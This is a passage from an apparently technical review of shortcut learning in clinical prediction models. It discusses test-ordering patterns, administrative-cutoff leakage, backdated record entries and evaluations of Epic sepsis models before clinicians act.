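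On a typical day with any results, more than half of the 39 tests were missing. The researchers trained a second network to reconstruct results they had hidden, then used it to fill in every missing value. The prediction model received a presence indicator for each test, but after imputation every indicator was set to "present" and carried no information. The model's input still revealed the number of days with results and the spacing between them. The researchers also averaged repeat tests from the same day, since a second test within hours usually means that a clinician is worried about the patient.

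Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the model cannot recover which tests doctors ordered. This may be too strong in principle, since by Le Morvan and colleagues' argument, values filled in by a fixed formula can be detected. It is unclear whether a network could learn to detect them from 3,125 training patients.

Across the 91 diagnoses with at least ten cases in the test data, the full model had a mean AUROC of 0.734. A control model that received no test results, only the number of measurements and the time they spanned, reached 0.649. This control isolates the testing schedule imperfectly, because the paper's baselines with a single type of summary also received the patient's age and sex. Its counts also appear to be separate for each test, in which case it had information about test orders that the full model was not given directly.

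The control, which reached 0.649, was probably also a simpler kind of model than the transformer, which reached 0.734. The paper's best simple model used summaries of the results and reached 0.710, so some of the gap between the control and the transformer may come from the type of model rather than the results.

Another control kept all the values and the number and spacing of test days, but mixed up which test each value belonged to, so a sodium result might be entered as creatinine. The mean AUROC fell to 0.57. The mix-up would have made little difference if the model relied mainly on the testing schedule, so this is good evidence that it uses the results of particular tests. But 0.57 doesn't measure how well the schedule predicts on its own, because a mislabeled result is worse for the network than a missing one. That is probably why the network did worse than the model with counts alone.

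The researchers also retrained the model without the imputation network, which presumably restored its access to the pattern of missing values. The median AUROC at the Munich hospital rose by only 0.001. Either the choice of tests added little predictive information there, or the missing values hurt the model's performance about as much as the pattern of missingness helped it.

If doctors order tests because they already suspect kidney disease, the results may reveal little about how early a model could have predicted it. As a further check, Lübberstedt and colleagues therefore excluded cases recorded within 90 days of the last test. The AUROC for death did not change, but it fell by 0.030 to 0.062 for the other groups of diagnoses. The drop was largest for infections, partly because this step also removed patients who had several infections, including later ones.

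### Why the gap between two AUROCs is not a share

The counts in the cancer study are 0.149 better than guessing and the full model is 0.234 better. The first figure is 64% of the second, but this doesn't mean that the testing schedule accounts for 64% of the full model's performance. The constructed hospital with 1,000 patients shows why.

In that hospital, a model that uses only whether doctors ordered lactate has an AUROC of 0.71. A model that uses the true severity has an AUROC of 0.80, and adding the lactate order doesn't change it. The lactate order therefore accounts for 70% of the improvement in AUROC from guessing to the best model if we add it first, but none if we add it after severity. Measured by squared error for the same patients, its share is 43%.

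Real data show the same overlap. In Shi and colleagues' study, a model using only counts had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.86 for the combined model and 0.5 for guessing. Adding counts to the values raised the AUROC by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error. Very sick patients tend to have more results as well as abnormal ones, so counts and values can each identify many of the same patients.

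The combined model may still have relied on the counts despite the small gain. When two inputs carry much the same information, a model can use either one and score about equally well. Which one it uses matters only when they no longer carry the same information, as happens when a hospital changes its testing habits.

Inputs can also contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. When Lübberstedt and colleagues blanked out both glucose and age, the AUROC for type 2 diabetes fell by 0.066, which was 0.017 more than the sum of the two separate losses. Contributions measured one at a time may therefore add up to more or less than the combined contribution.

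An AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. The cancer model scored 0.73 for metastatic disease over all patients, but 0.61 among those with myeloma and 0.64 among those with ovarian cancer. Codes for metastases were much more common in ovarian cancer than in myeloma, so the model could raise its overall AUROC by telling the two cancers apart. Yang and colleagues raise a related problem with evaluations that stop when a clinician first acts. Stopping there changes which patients and predictions count and how common the outcome is, so the drop in AUROC does not measure how much clinical judgment contributed.

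An AUROC from the recording pattern alone is still useful because it shows how much predictive information a model could get from this shortcut. Only tests on a particular model can show whether it relies on the shortcut.

### Intensive care, wards and outpatient clinics

Four of these studies report an AUROC for the recording pattern or something close to it:

| Study | Patients and outcome | Pattern | Fuller data |
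|---|---|---|---|
| Sharafoddini and colleagues | Intensive care, 30-day mortality | 0.68 | up to 0.79 |
| Shi and colleagues | Intensive care, death within 12 hours | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues | All hospital stays over one day, death in hospital | 0.89, with treatments and demographics | 0.95, at other hospitals |
| Lübberstedt and colleagues | Cancer care, new diagnoses within two years | 0.649, probably with age and sex | 0.734 |

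The settings cannot be ranked from the table because the outcomes, time horizons and inputs differ. In any setting, death within 12 hours is probably easier to predict from staff behavior than a complication two years away. Sharafoddini and colleagues suspect that missing tests are more informative on general wards than in intensive care, where fewer data are missing, but they had no ward patients to test this. The billing study covers whole hospitals and does not separate wards from intensive care.

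Having a test ordered can suggest good health in outpatient care and illness on a ward. A cholesterol test suggests a person well enough to come in for a checkup, while a blood gas test suggests someone who may be struggling to breathe. A model given only the total number of tests can't distinguish the two. A separate indicator for each test makes this possible, so using one may matter more in a dataset that combines clinics and wards.

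Agniel and colleagues found that results were more accurate predictors than timing for 56 tests, including lactate, troponin, albumin and hemoglobin. Lactate therefore differs here from the constructed hospital, where only the order was predictive. For another 36 tests, including the urine test for nitrite and the blood alcohol screen, neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. An earlier study that Agniel and colleagues cite suggests that the timing of diagnosis codes may also be a weak signal.

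The recording pattern also predicts little where staff order the same tests for everyone, as on the first day in intensive care, or where they order tests in panels. In the Munich cancer clinics, staff usually measure sodium as part of a metabolic panel, and rarely because a doctor is worried about sodium.

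## Record dates and follow-up time as shortcuts

A recording pattern can also show how old a record is. If a ward got new software in 2016, a column that only the new software fills separates patients admitted before the change from those admitted after it. Diagnosis codes can also indicate a record's age, because American hospitals switched to a new edition of the code list on October 1, 2015. Ramadan and colleagues translated the newer codes in MIMIC-IV into the older edition to analyze both periods together.

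A record's date limits how long researchers can have followed the patient, even though it may have nothing to do with the patient's health. In *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show that a model can learn to predict the length of follow-up instead of the patient's risk. They call this administrative-cutoff leakage.

### Censoring and the cutoff date

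A model of five-year cancer risk needs patients whose outcomes over five years are on record. But some patients move away after two years, and others are still healthy when data collection ends. Statisticians call these patients censored. Their records show that the event had not happened by a certain time, but not whether it happened later. If T is the time from a patient's record to the event, and C is the time from the record to the end of observation, the dataset contains only

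observed time U = min(T, C)

and an event marker, which is 1 if T ≤ C and 0 otherwise.

An administrative cutoff is the fixed date after which a dataset records no further outcomes. A patient whose record has the date D can have at most

A = cutoff − D

of follow-up. Methods for censored data usually assume that, among patients with the same inputs, C carries no information about T. The familiar violation is informative censoring, in which, for example, patients who feel worse stop coming to appointments. Administrative-cutoff leakage needs no such link between illness and dropping out.

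Take a constructed dataset with a cutoff at the start of 2026. It has 1,000 patients with records from the start of 2019 and 1,000 with records from the start of 2024. In each group, 20 patients develop cancer every year, so everyone's five-year risk is 10%. The first group has seven years of possible follow-up and the second has two:

| Record date | Cancer within five years | Cancer-free at five years | Unknown |
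|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 2024 | 40 | 0 | 960 |

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on the patients with a known five-year outcome and drops the other 960. Every remaining patient from 2024 has cancer, so a model that can infer the year from its inputs will learn a risk of 10% for 2019 and 100% for 2024. On held-out patients with the same kind of labels, it will have an AUROC of 0.64, even though all patients had the same risk of cancer.

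Despite its name, this problem is closer to a shortcut than to a leak, because the clues about the date are still there when the model is in use. But they no longer separate patients, since every new patient has a recent record. The model in the example would probably rate all new patients as almost certain to develop cancer.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, had already derived what such classifiers learn. With enough data, if the inputs identify each person's censoring time, the predicted chance of staying event-free follows the true curve up to that time and then drops to zero. They also simulated 10,000 people with identical risks, and a neural network given a stand-in for the censoring time predicted curves of roughly this shape.

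### Two kinds of leakage, and real change in risk

Censoring is symmetric when the cutoff shortens follow-up equally for patients who will have the event and patients who won't, as in the example. The censoring time is then C = min(G, cutoff − D), where G is the time at which the patient would have dropped out without the cutoff. This censoring inflates the AUROC for a fixed horizon, because patients with recent records can count as cases but not as controls.

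Symmetric censoring has little effect on another common score, Harrell's C-index. The C-index uses pairs in which one patient had the event while the other was still under observation, and measures how often the model gave the first patient the higher risk. For example, it compares a patient whose cancer appeared at 18 months only with patients who were followed for longer. Among patients still under observation at 18 months, those with recent records are no more likely than the others to develop cancer then.

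Observation often ends earlier for healthy patients. A cancer diagnosis can enter the data whenever it happens, but staff can record that a woman is still cancer-free only when she returns. Suppose two women have mammograms in January 2024. One gets a cancer diagnosis in November 2025, so her observed time is 22 months. The other stays healthy and has her last screening in January 2025. Her observed time is 12 months, although the cutoff allowed 24, so she is missing from the comparison at 22 months.

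Older records have had more years to collect follow-up visits, so the healthy women missing from the data are mostly those with recent mammograms. Xu and colleagues call this asymmetric censoring. It makes recent records look riskier, which affects both the C-index and the AUROC.

A disease can also become more common over the years, or screening can get better at finding it. In either case, the date affects T itself, so a model that uses the date is using real information about risk. A remedy for administrative-cutoff leakage should not remove these trends.

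### How to check for it

Xu and colleagues test whether the inputs reveal the date by training a separate model to predict the date from those inputs, without using outcomes. If this model does better than one trained on shuffled dates, a prediction model could also infer the date.

They also calculate the administrative cutoff rate, which is the share of records too recent to have n years of follow-up:

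cutoff rate(n) = (number of records with D > cutoff − n) / (number of records)

In the constructed dataset, this is 50% for a five-year horizon and zero for a two-year horizon.

The date-only benchmark uses the date itself as a risk score and counts later records as riskier:

AUROC_n(D) = P(D_i > D_j | i had the event within n years, j was event-free beyond n years)

This gives the example's 0.64 when ties count as half. The same calculation for the C-index shows how much the date could inflate it.

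A model may have access to the date without using it. Outcome-conditional date concordance (OCDC) therefore tests the predictions of a trained model. It takes pairs of patients with the same event marker and nearly the same observed time, and measures how often the one with the later record gets the higher predicted risk:

OCDC_n = P(risk_n(i) > risk_n(j) | same event marker, |U_i − U_j| ≤ w, D_i > D_j)

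The researcher chooses the tolerance w, and ties again count as half. One such pair might be a woman who moved away 18 months after a mammogram in 2019 and a woman whose last visit was 18 months after a mammogram in 2024, both cancer-free. A model that ignores the date should give the later record the higher risk in about half of all pairs. A value well above 0.5 is a warning sign, but a real trend in the disease can also produce a high value, so researchers also need to check the cutoff rate and event rates over time.

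### Results in simulated records

Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 records with dates from 2018 to 2025 and a cutoff in 2026. Of the 128 features in each record, 32 depended on the date and 96 were noise. Patients had the event at a rate of about 7% a year, regardless of their features, and dropped out at random after ten years on average. For a five-year horizon, 57% of the records were too recent to have full follow-up by the cutoff.

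The date alone predicted the five-year outcome with an AUROC of 0.745 under symmetric censoring and 0.824 under asymmetric censoring. Three kinds of model then predicted the outcome from the features, without being given the date. Under symmetric censoring, a classifier with a separate output for each horizon reached 0.740, and a discrete-time survival model, which estimates risk interval by interval, reached 0.733. The Cox model stayed near chance at 0.453. It learns by comparing each patient who has the event with those still under observation at the same point in follow-up, so symmetric censoring does not train it to favor recent records. Under asymmetric censoring, all three models had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.83 and C-indexes of about 0.61.

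The discrete-time model's failure under symmetric censoring is surprising, because survival models are supposed to handle censored patients. It may have failed because such models divide follow-up into intervals. A patient who has the event partway through an interval counts as a case, but one whose follow-up ends partway through may not count as event-free.

The simulation also included a scenario with a real trend, in which the latest records had an event rate about 4.5 times that of the earliest. For all three scenarios, the researchers tried to correct the discrete-time model's five-year AUROC:

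| Scenario | No remedy | Reweighting | Longer follow-up | Dropping recent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric censoring | 0.733 | 0.704 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Asymmetric censoring | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.513 | 0.630 |
| Real trend | 0.814 | 0.787 | 0.581 | 0.532 |

Reweighting gives extra weight to patients who stayed under observation, so that they stand in for similar patients who did not. It helped little here, because no patient with a recent record had five event-free years, so there were no such patients to give extra weight to. Weighting can also mislead. Kvamme and Borgan found that when the inputs identified the censoring times, their weighted score ranked the network whose survival estimates dropped to zero above the true survival curve.

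Longer follow-up removed the leakage in both censoring scenarios. Dropping recent records removed it only under symmetric censoring, because under asymmetric censoring the remaining healthy patients with newer records still had shorter documented follow-up.

Much of the apparent accuracy in the third scenario came from the 2026 cutoff, which applied there too, even though risk really was rising. With longer follow-up, the AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.581. Xu and colleagues attribute the high scores to the real trend, but this drop shows why it is risky to attribute a strong date effect to a known trend in the disease.

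### Mammograms before and after five more years

The same researchers then tested the idea on 25,511 screening mammograms from 8,702 women, taken between January 2013 and August 2020. The original outcome data also ended in August 2020, so later exams had a median of 1.3 years of documented follow-up, compared with 4.5 years for earlier ones. Extending the outcome data to August 2025 raised the median to 5.9 years but left the images and their dates unchanged. The researchers trained the same kind of image network on each version of the outcome data.

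A separate network could infer the year of an exam from the image with an AUROC of 0.83. The table compares how well the date alone and the cancer model predicted cancer in the two versions:

| Horizon | Exams too recent, original data | Date alone, original | Model, original | Date alone, extended | Model, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 56% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
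| 4 years | 73% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 86% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

In the original data, the model seemed to perform better at longer prediction horizons. This alone should have raised suspicion, since a mammogram is unlikely to be more informative about cancer in five years than about cancer in two. With extended follow-up, the AUROC was 0.68 at every horizon.

The OCDC fell from 0.56–0.58 to 0.49. An OCDC of 0.58 is only slightly above chance, but a small preference for later exams can raise the AUROC a lot when dates separate nearly all cases from controls. The extended data also gave the second model more complete outcomes to learn from, so the drop from 0.86 to 0.68 can't be attributed to leakage alone. The date-only results avoid this problem because they involve no training, and they show that the original five-year test almost entirely measured differences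 in exam dates.

Xu and colleagues used one hospital's image collection and did not test a model of laboratory results or diagnosis codes. The mechanism requires only inputs that reveal the date and a cutoff that limits follow-up, so it should also apply to health records with long-term outcomes. The size of the effect in those records has not yet been measured.

### What the follow-up rule costs

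Xu and colleagues propose a simple rule. For a prediction n years ahead, even the latest record in the dataset must have at least n years of possible follow-up:

cutoff − latest D ≥ n

Developers can meet the rule by collecting outcomes for longer, dropping recent records or predicting over a shorter horizon. Collecting outcomes for longer is best if there is time, but in the mammogram study it took five more years of outcomes. Dropping recent records would have removed 57% of the simulated data and, by the mammogram study's cutoff rate, 86% of the mammograms at a five-year horizon.

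The discarded records also most resemble the patients a new model will be used on. With a 2026 data cutoff, a model predicting five-year outcomes would have no training records from after 2021, so it would not reflect newer scanners, treatments and testing habits. A shorter prediction horizon keeps more of the data but changes the clinical question. Developers could instead try to remove clues about the date from the inputs, though some may remain.

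Kvamme and Borgan offer a version of the rule that discards less data, for use only in evaluation. Their administrative Brier score is the average squared error at time t among people whose possible follow-up is at least t. In the constructed dataset, the score would exclude all patients from 2024 at five years, including the 40 with a recorded cancer, but include them at two years. It requires a known censoring time for everyone, which an administrative cutoff provides.

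### Entries dated before they were available

A cutoff hardly affects predictions over a single day. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its intensive care model each patient's admission year directly, but most of the model's outcomes fall within the next 24 hours, so a cutoff years later rarely excludes them. For such predictions, the dates of individual entries are more likely to cause problems.

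Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, describe software that stores two times for each entry, when the event happened and when its information became available. At a prediction time t, a model should receive an entry only if

event time ≤ t and availability time ≤ t.

Selecting entries by event time alone would give a model the surgical patient's culture result about two days early.

To measure the effect of wrong dates, the researchers took 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients with stays of at least 72 hours. They predicted death by the day after discharge, using logistic regression on counts of the codes in each record. One version of the records followed the rule above. Another moved all diagnoses from the stay to the time of admission, as can happen when someone converts a table of diagnoses that has no times. Six hours after admission, the AUROCs were:

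| | Tested on correctly timed records | Tested on backdated records |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctly timed records | 0.829 | 0.721 |
| Trained on backdated records | 0.642 | 0.965 |

A developer who backdated the diagnoses throughout would report 0.965, but the same model would reach only 0.642 in a hospital, where the diagnoses do not exist yet. A model trained with correct dates would reach 0.829 there, so backdating also produces a worse model. Part of the drop comes from the mismatch between the training records and those the model is used on, since the correctly trained model also did worse on backdated records, even though they contained more information. The pattern was similar at 12, 24 and 48 hours.

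Backdating every diagnosis is an extreme case, but Ramadan and colleagues found that many published models make a similar mistake. They also warn against using flags that mark a diagnosis as present on admission to solve this, because coders assign these flags after the codes. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* avoids the problem by excluding the current stay's diagnosis codes.

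Smaller timing errors have smaller effects. When Yang, Wang and colleagues tested two models on correctly timed records, the one trained with event times alone scored within 0.012 of the correctly trained one. *EarlyDx* (2026) tested a model that lists a patient's diagnoses at the end of an emergency visit. Switching from event time to storage time removed 19.3% of radiology reports and 2.7% of laboratory results. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were correct with the share of correct diagnoses it found, fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

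The effect was smaller still in a check by Lyu and colleagues, whose data included 10.15% of notes dated before they were created. The researchers moved every note to the time when staff first filed it and retrained their comparison model, which uses summary tables of the record. Its mean AUROC over 44 prediction tasks fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about as much as it varies between two training runs. The inputs contained the type of each note but not its text, so a misdated note could reveal little more than that someone would write it. The check did not test the TWICE model itself or any model that reads the text of notes.

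A single misdated text can reveal the answer to a test question. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) examined two sets of test questions built from MIMIC-IV, both of which selected entries by event time. In a question about a patient's diagnosis, the model had access to a discharge summary that named the diagnosis, a flare of Crohn's disease, even though staff had stored the summary only after the prediction time.

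These results suggest that the damage depends less on how many entries have the wrong date than on how much those entries reveal about later events. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only the time at which the record system stored an entry, but this isn't always possible. In a Colorado dataset that Yang, Wang and colleagues converted, 99.8% of timed events had no availability time, so the software had to treat the information as available immediately.

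Developers can also run a model on live data and again on data extracted later for the same period, then compare the results. Ötles, Oh and colleagues did this in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) for a model that predicts a bowel infection caught in the hospital. Over 26,864 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.767 on live data and 0.783 on the later extract. The gap was small and not statistically significant. Most of the largest differences between individual scores were due to days when the live system failed.

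Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a machine learning model*, found that late entries could change which model looked best. Their models forecast how many intensive care beds a London hospital group would need after planned operations. One used routine clinical data, and a larger one added booking forms and preoperative assessments. These forms were 85–95% complete in past records but only 45–55% complete in live data before surgery. At the largest site, the larger model had a lower typical error on past data (0.98 beds against 1.10) but a higher one on live data (1.37 against 1.28). The live test covered only 710 operations over three weeks, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the smaller model also did better at the other two sites.

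## What happens when testing habits or the moment of use change

A model that uses the recording pattern can fail even if every entry has the right date. Staff may start ordering a test for other reasons, so an order no longer means what it did in the training data. Or a hospital may want a prediction before any doctor suspects a problem, when the orders that made the model accurate have not been placed yet.

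### When a test becomes routine

In the constructed hospital with 1,000 patients, 20.8% of patients with a lactate order died, compared with 3.9% of those without one. Suppose a model has learned only these two numbers, and the hospital then adds lactate to its admission panel. Every patient now has an order, so the model predicts a 20.8% risk for all of them, although their average risk is still 8%. This amounts to 208 predicted deaths instead of 80, and the model's AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.5. Its average squared error rises to 0.0901, higher than the 0.0736 from predicting 8% for everyone. If a supply shortage stopped all lactate testing instead, the model would predict a 3.9% risk for everyone, or about 39 deaths.

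Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated changes of this kind. He generated 20,000 artificial patients with two risk factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. One factor, M, could be measured, as cholesterol can. The other, U, never entered the record. The two formulas were

chance of the outcome = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 3M − 5U))

chance that M is missing = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 + 2M + 2U + 4MU))

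About 34% of patients had the outcome, and M was missing for about half. The chance of a missing value was 95% for a patient with both factors at 0 and below 1% for a patient with both at 1, so a missing value was a hint that U was low too.

Groenwold trained one logistic regression with a missing-value indicator and another after multiple imputation, which fills gaps with random draws based on the other data. He then applied both to 20,000 new patients under four testing policies. Groenwold's AUROCs were:

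| Who has M measured in the new data | With indicator | With multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| The same kinds of patients as before | 0.699 | 0.622 |
| Everyone | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| A random half | 0.541 | 0.663 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | – |

With unchanged testing, the indicator model did better than a model trained and tested on complete data (0.663), because whether a value was missing gave information about U. Once everyone had the test, the indicator model ranked patients as well as the complete-data model but overestimated their risk by an average of 10 percentage points, because patients with a recorded value had been sicker in training. Random testing worsened the ranking more, because the model had learned to assign low risk to patients with missing values, and those patients were now selected at random.

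Multiple imputation looks robust in the table, but that result is probably too favorable because the imputation used the outcome, apparently in the new data as well, and nobody knows the outcome when a model is in use. Groenwold recommends no single method and stresses that the results come from one set of artificial data. He advises developers to work out in advance who will get the test once the model is in use.

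### When the model changes the testing

Using a prediction model can itself change which patients get tested. Groenwold describes a general practitioner who does not measure a patient's cholesterol because the patient seems to be at low risk, so a missing value suggests low risk. But once doctors learn that cholesterol affects the risk score, they may measure it in more patients, and a missing value will no longer indicate the same risk. Groenwold expects this mainly with printed score charts, which list their predictors. Software that flags high-risk patients without showing its inputs may not change testing habits.

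But a flag can also prompt a test that helps define the outcome it predicts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the record-software company Epic Systems supplies to hundreds of American hospitals. Staff could see the model's alerts during the study. An alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which the study's definition of sepsis required. The alert would then help produce the label it had predicted, and the model would look more accurate than it was.

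The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new version went live, which suggests the effect was small. However, all four health systems were already using alerts from the first version, so their earlier rates may have included the same effect.

### From one hospital to another

Lasko and colleagues note that the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on data from elsewhere. They count the same hospital at a later date as a new site, because its practices may have changed. Adding data from a second site to the training set usually restores performance there, but the model may then perform little better than chance at a third.

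Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, tested whether the mask still helps at a new hospital. They trained recurrent networks on intensive care records, with and without the mask. For sepsis, they trained on 20,336 patients from one American hospital system and tested on 20,000 from another.

| Task | Test patients | AUROC without mask | AUROC with mask |
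|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Same hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Stay longer than three days | Same hospital | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Sepsis, judged from the whole record | New hospital | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | New hospital | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The mask still helped at the second hospital when the network had access to the whole record. Singh and colleagues conclude that the mask does not harm generalization in such tasks. But a whole record includes tests that doctors ordered after recognizing sepsis, so the result may mean only that the two American hospitals respond to known sepsis in similar ways.

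In the hourly task, which is closer to bedside use, the mask gave no overall benefit. It led to earlier detection but also to more false alarms, and the difference of 0.009 is within the margin of error. Because the researchers report this task only for the second hospital, it is unclear whether the lack of benefit was due to the change of hospital or to the task. Both networks also learned from a flaw in the hourly data, which was that only patients with sepsis remained after about 90 hours.

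The sepsis data came from a 2019 competition whose organizers also tested the entries on data from a third hospital system, which no entrant had seen. Scores dropped substantially there, and according to Singh and colleagues, they dropped more for models with elaborate missingness features than for models with simple indicators or none. The entries also differed in other ways, but this result is stronger evidence against the mask than the researchers' own whole-record result.

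The benefit also varied between groups of patients. The mask raised the AUROC for predicting long stays from 0.707 to 0.862 in patients aged 35 or under, but only from 0.790 to 0.797 in those aged 55 to 65. It slightly lowered the AUROC for predicting death in two of the six age groups. The youngest group had only 268 patients, so its figures are imprecise. Still, a hospital with an older population or a different mix of intensive care units might gain less from the mask even if its staff ordered tests in the same way.

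Testing habits are only one reason why accuracy varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first Epic Sepsis Model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 99.7% of the variation in their results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to spot in patients who have cancer or several conditions.

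### Predicting sepsis before anyone has acted

A model can also lose its informative orders without leaving the hospital, if staff need its prediction early enough. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this with the first Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that updates each patient's score every 20 minutes and includes antibiotics among its inputs. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical center, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score before a given cutoff:

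| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment planning were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these came before the patient met the criteria, and the first was most often the lactate test. An evaluation limited to predictions made before the criteria were met therefore still includes many made after doctors had begun to act. Similarly, in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians were asked about eight real cases, and on average they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours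 before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition.

The drop to 0.47 does not by itself show that the model had been relying on doctors' orders, because early predictions also have less data of every kind. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment planning and 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 for earlier predictions. Because this model didn't use orders, its drop of 0.09 suggests that much of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 came from the difficulty of predicting early. The additional 0.06 is consistent with reliance on orders.

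The scoring method may also have contributed. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. A patient with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders had the entire stay to reach a high score. This could push an AUROC below 0.5 even if the model's early scores were somewhat informative.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Epic replied that other organizations, with different workflows, had published on the model's benefits for patients. Both can be true, since an alert might help by speeding up treatment for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis.

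### Why the updated model's figures are not comparable

Wong and colleagues ran the same kind of check on the second version, using 227,091 hospital and emergency department visits. The AUROC was 0.82–0.92 across four health systems when they counted all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was 0.80–0.90 when they stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier. The AUROC fell by 0.03 or less at each health system.

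It would be easy to conclude that the update took the model from 0.47 to at least 0.80. But the two studies differ in almost every respect that affects an AUROC:

| | Kamran and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | First version, as supplied | Second version, adjusted to local data |
| Patients | Inpatients at one center | Inpatients and emergency visits in four systems |
| Median stay without sepsis | 86 hours | About 5 to 24 hours |
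| Definition of sepsis | Two US government definitions | Sepsis-3 |
| Signs that doctors had acted | Antibiotics, lactate, cultures, fluids | Antibiotics, lactate, cultures |

On Wong and colleagues' data, even the first version had an AUROC of 0.65–0.84 before patients met the criteria, compared with 0.62 in the earlier study. The second version did better than the first on the same patients, including before doctors had acted. This comparison is fairer than one between studies, although only the second version had been adjusted to each health system.

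The mix of patients alone can change a model's AUROC substantially. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham health system without showing staff its scores. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 over all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the sick ones.

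Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under Medicare's definition and 0.85 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition.

Sepsis-3 adds a difficulty because it counts a patient as a case only after doctors have ordered a culture and antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues also used the culture or the antibiotics to set the time of onset, so excluding predictions made after those orders removed little or nothing, and the AUROC did not fall.

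With the cutoff at the first lactate order instead, the model's performance score fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This looks like reliance on the lactate order, but a measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests the cutoff also changed which patients were included. For example, if patients who never had a lactate order dropped out, those who remained would be sicker and harder to tell apart.

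Results also depend on whether researchers evaluate a model by patient or by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did both for the second version of the model in 31,951 hospital visits. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86. Checking scores hour by hour against sepsis in the next eight hours gave 0.62. The second figure is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

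Only the change within each study can be compared. At Michigan, the first version had no measurable ability to identify septic patients before doctors acted. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the second version kept most of its accuracy. It is still unknown how much of this difference comes from the update.

### Recognition proxies and their limits

These studies used orders as a stand-in for the moment at which a doctor first suspected sepsis. Yang and colleagues call such a stand-in a recognition proxy. It is a recorded event taken as a sign that clinicians already suspected a problem. They propose an evaluation framework built around it:

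1. Developers state which patients the model is for, at what stage of care it should work, what it predicts and how far ahead.
2. They trace the important inputs to their origins. A blood pressure reading from a routine round exists whether or not anyone is worried, but an unplanned reading may not.
3. If the model is meant to work before recognition, they choose a proxy in advance and test only the predictions made before it. They then repeat the test with other plausible proxies.
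4. If the model is meant for another hospital, they test it there as well.

Yang and colleagues discuss four kinds of proxy:

| Proxy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written suspicion | A ward note that mentions a possible bile leak | Staff may write it late or not at all |
| Investigation | Blood culture, lactate test, scan | May be routine |
| Treatment | Antibiotics, transfer to intensive care | Follows a decision already made |
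| Documentation | Diagnosis code, complication grade | May come days later |

A late proxy makes a model look better, because predictions made after a doctor became worried still count as early. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids but 0.53 before the first blood culture. A routine order has the opposite effect, because it can end the test period before anyone is worried. In that study, 38% of the lactate orders came from order sets, so some may not have reflected a specific concern about lactate. A doctor may also have been worried about a patient without any proxy.

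The framework also separates two meanings of an early warning:

event time − alert time = (proxy time − alert time) + (event time − proxy time)

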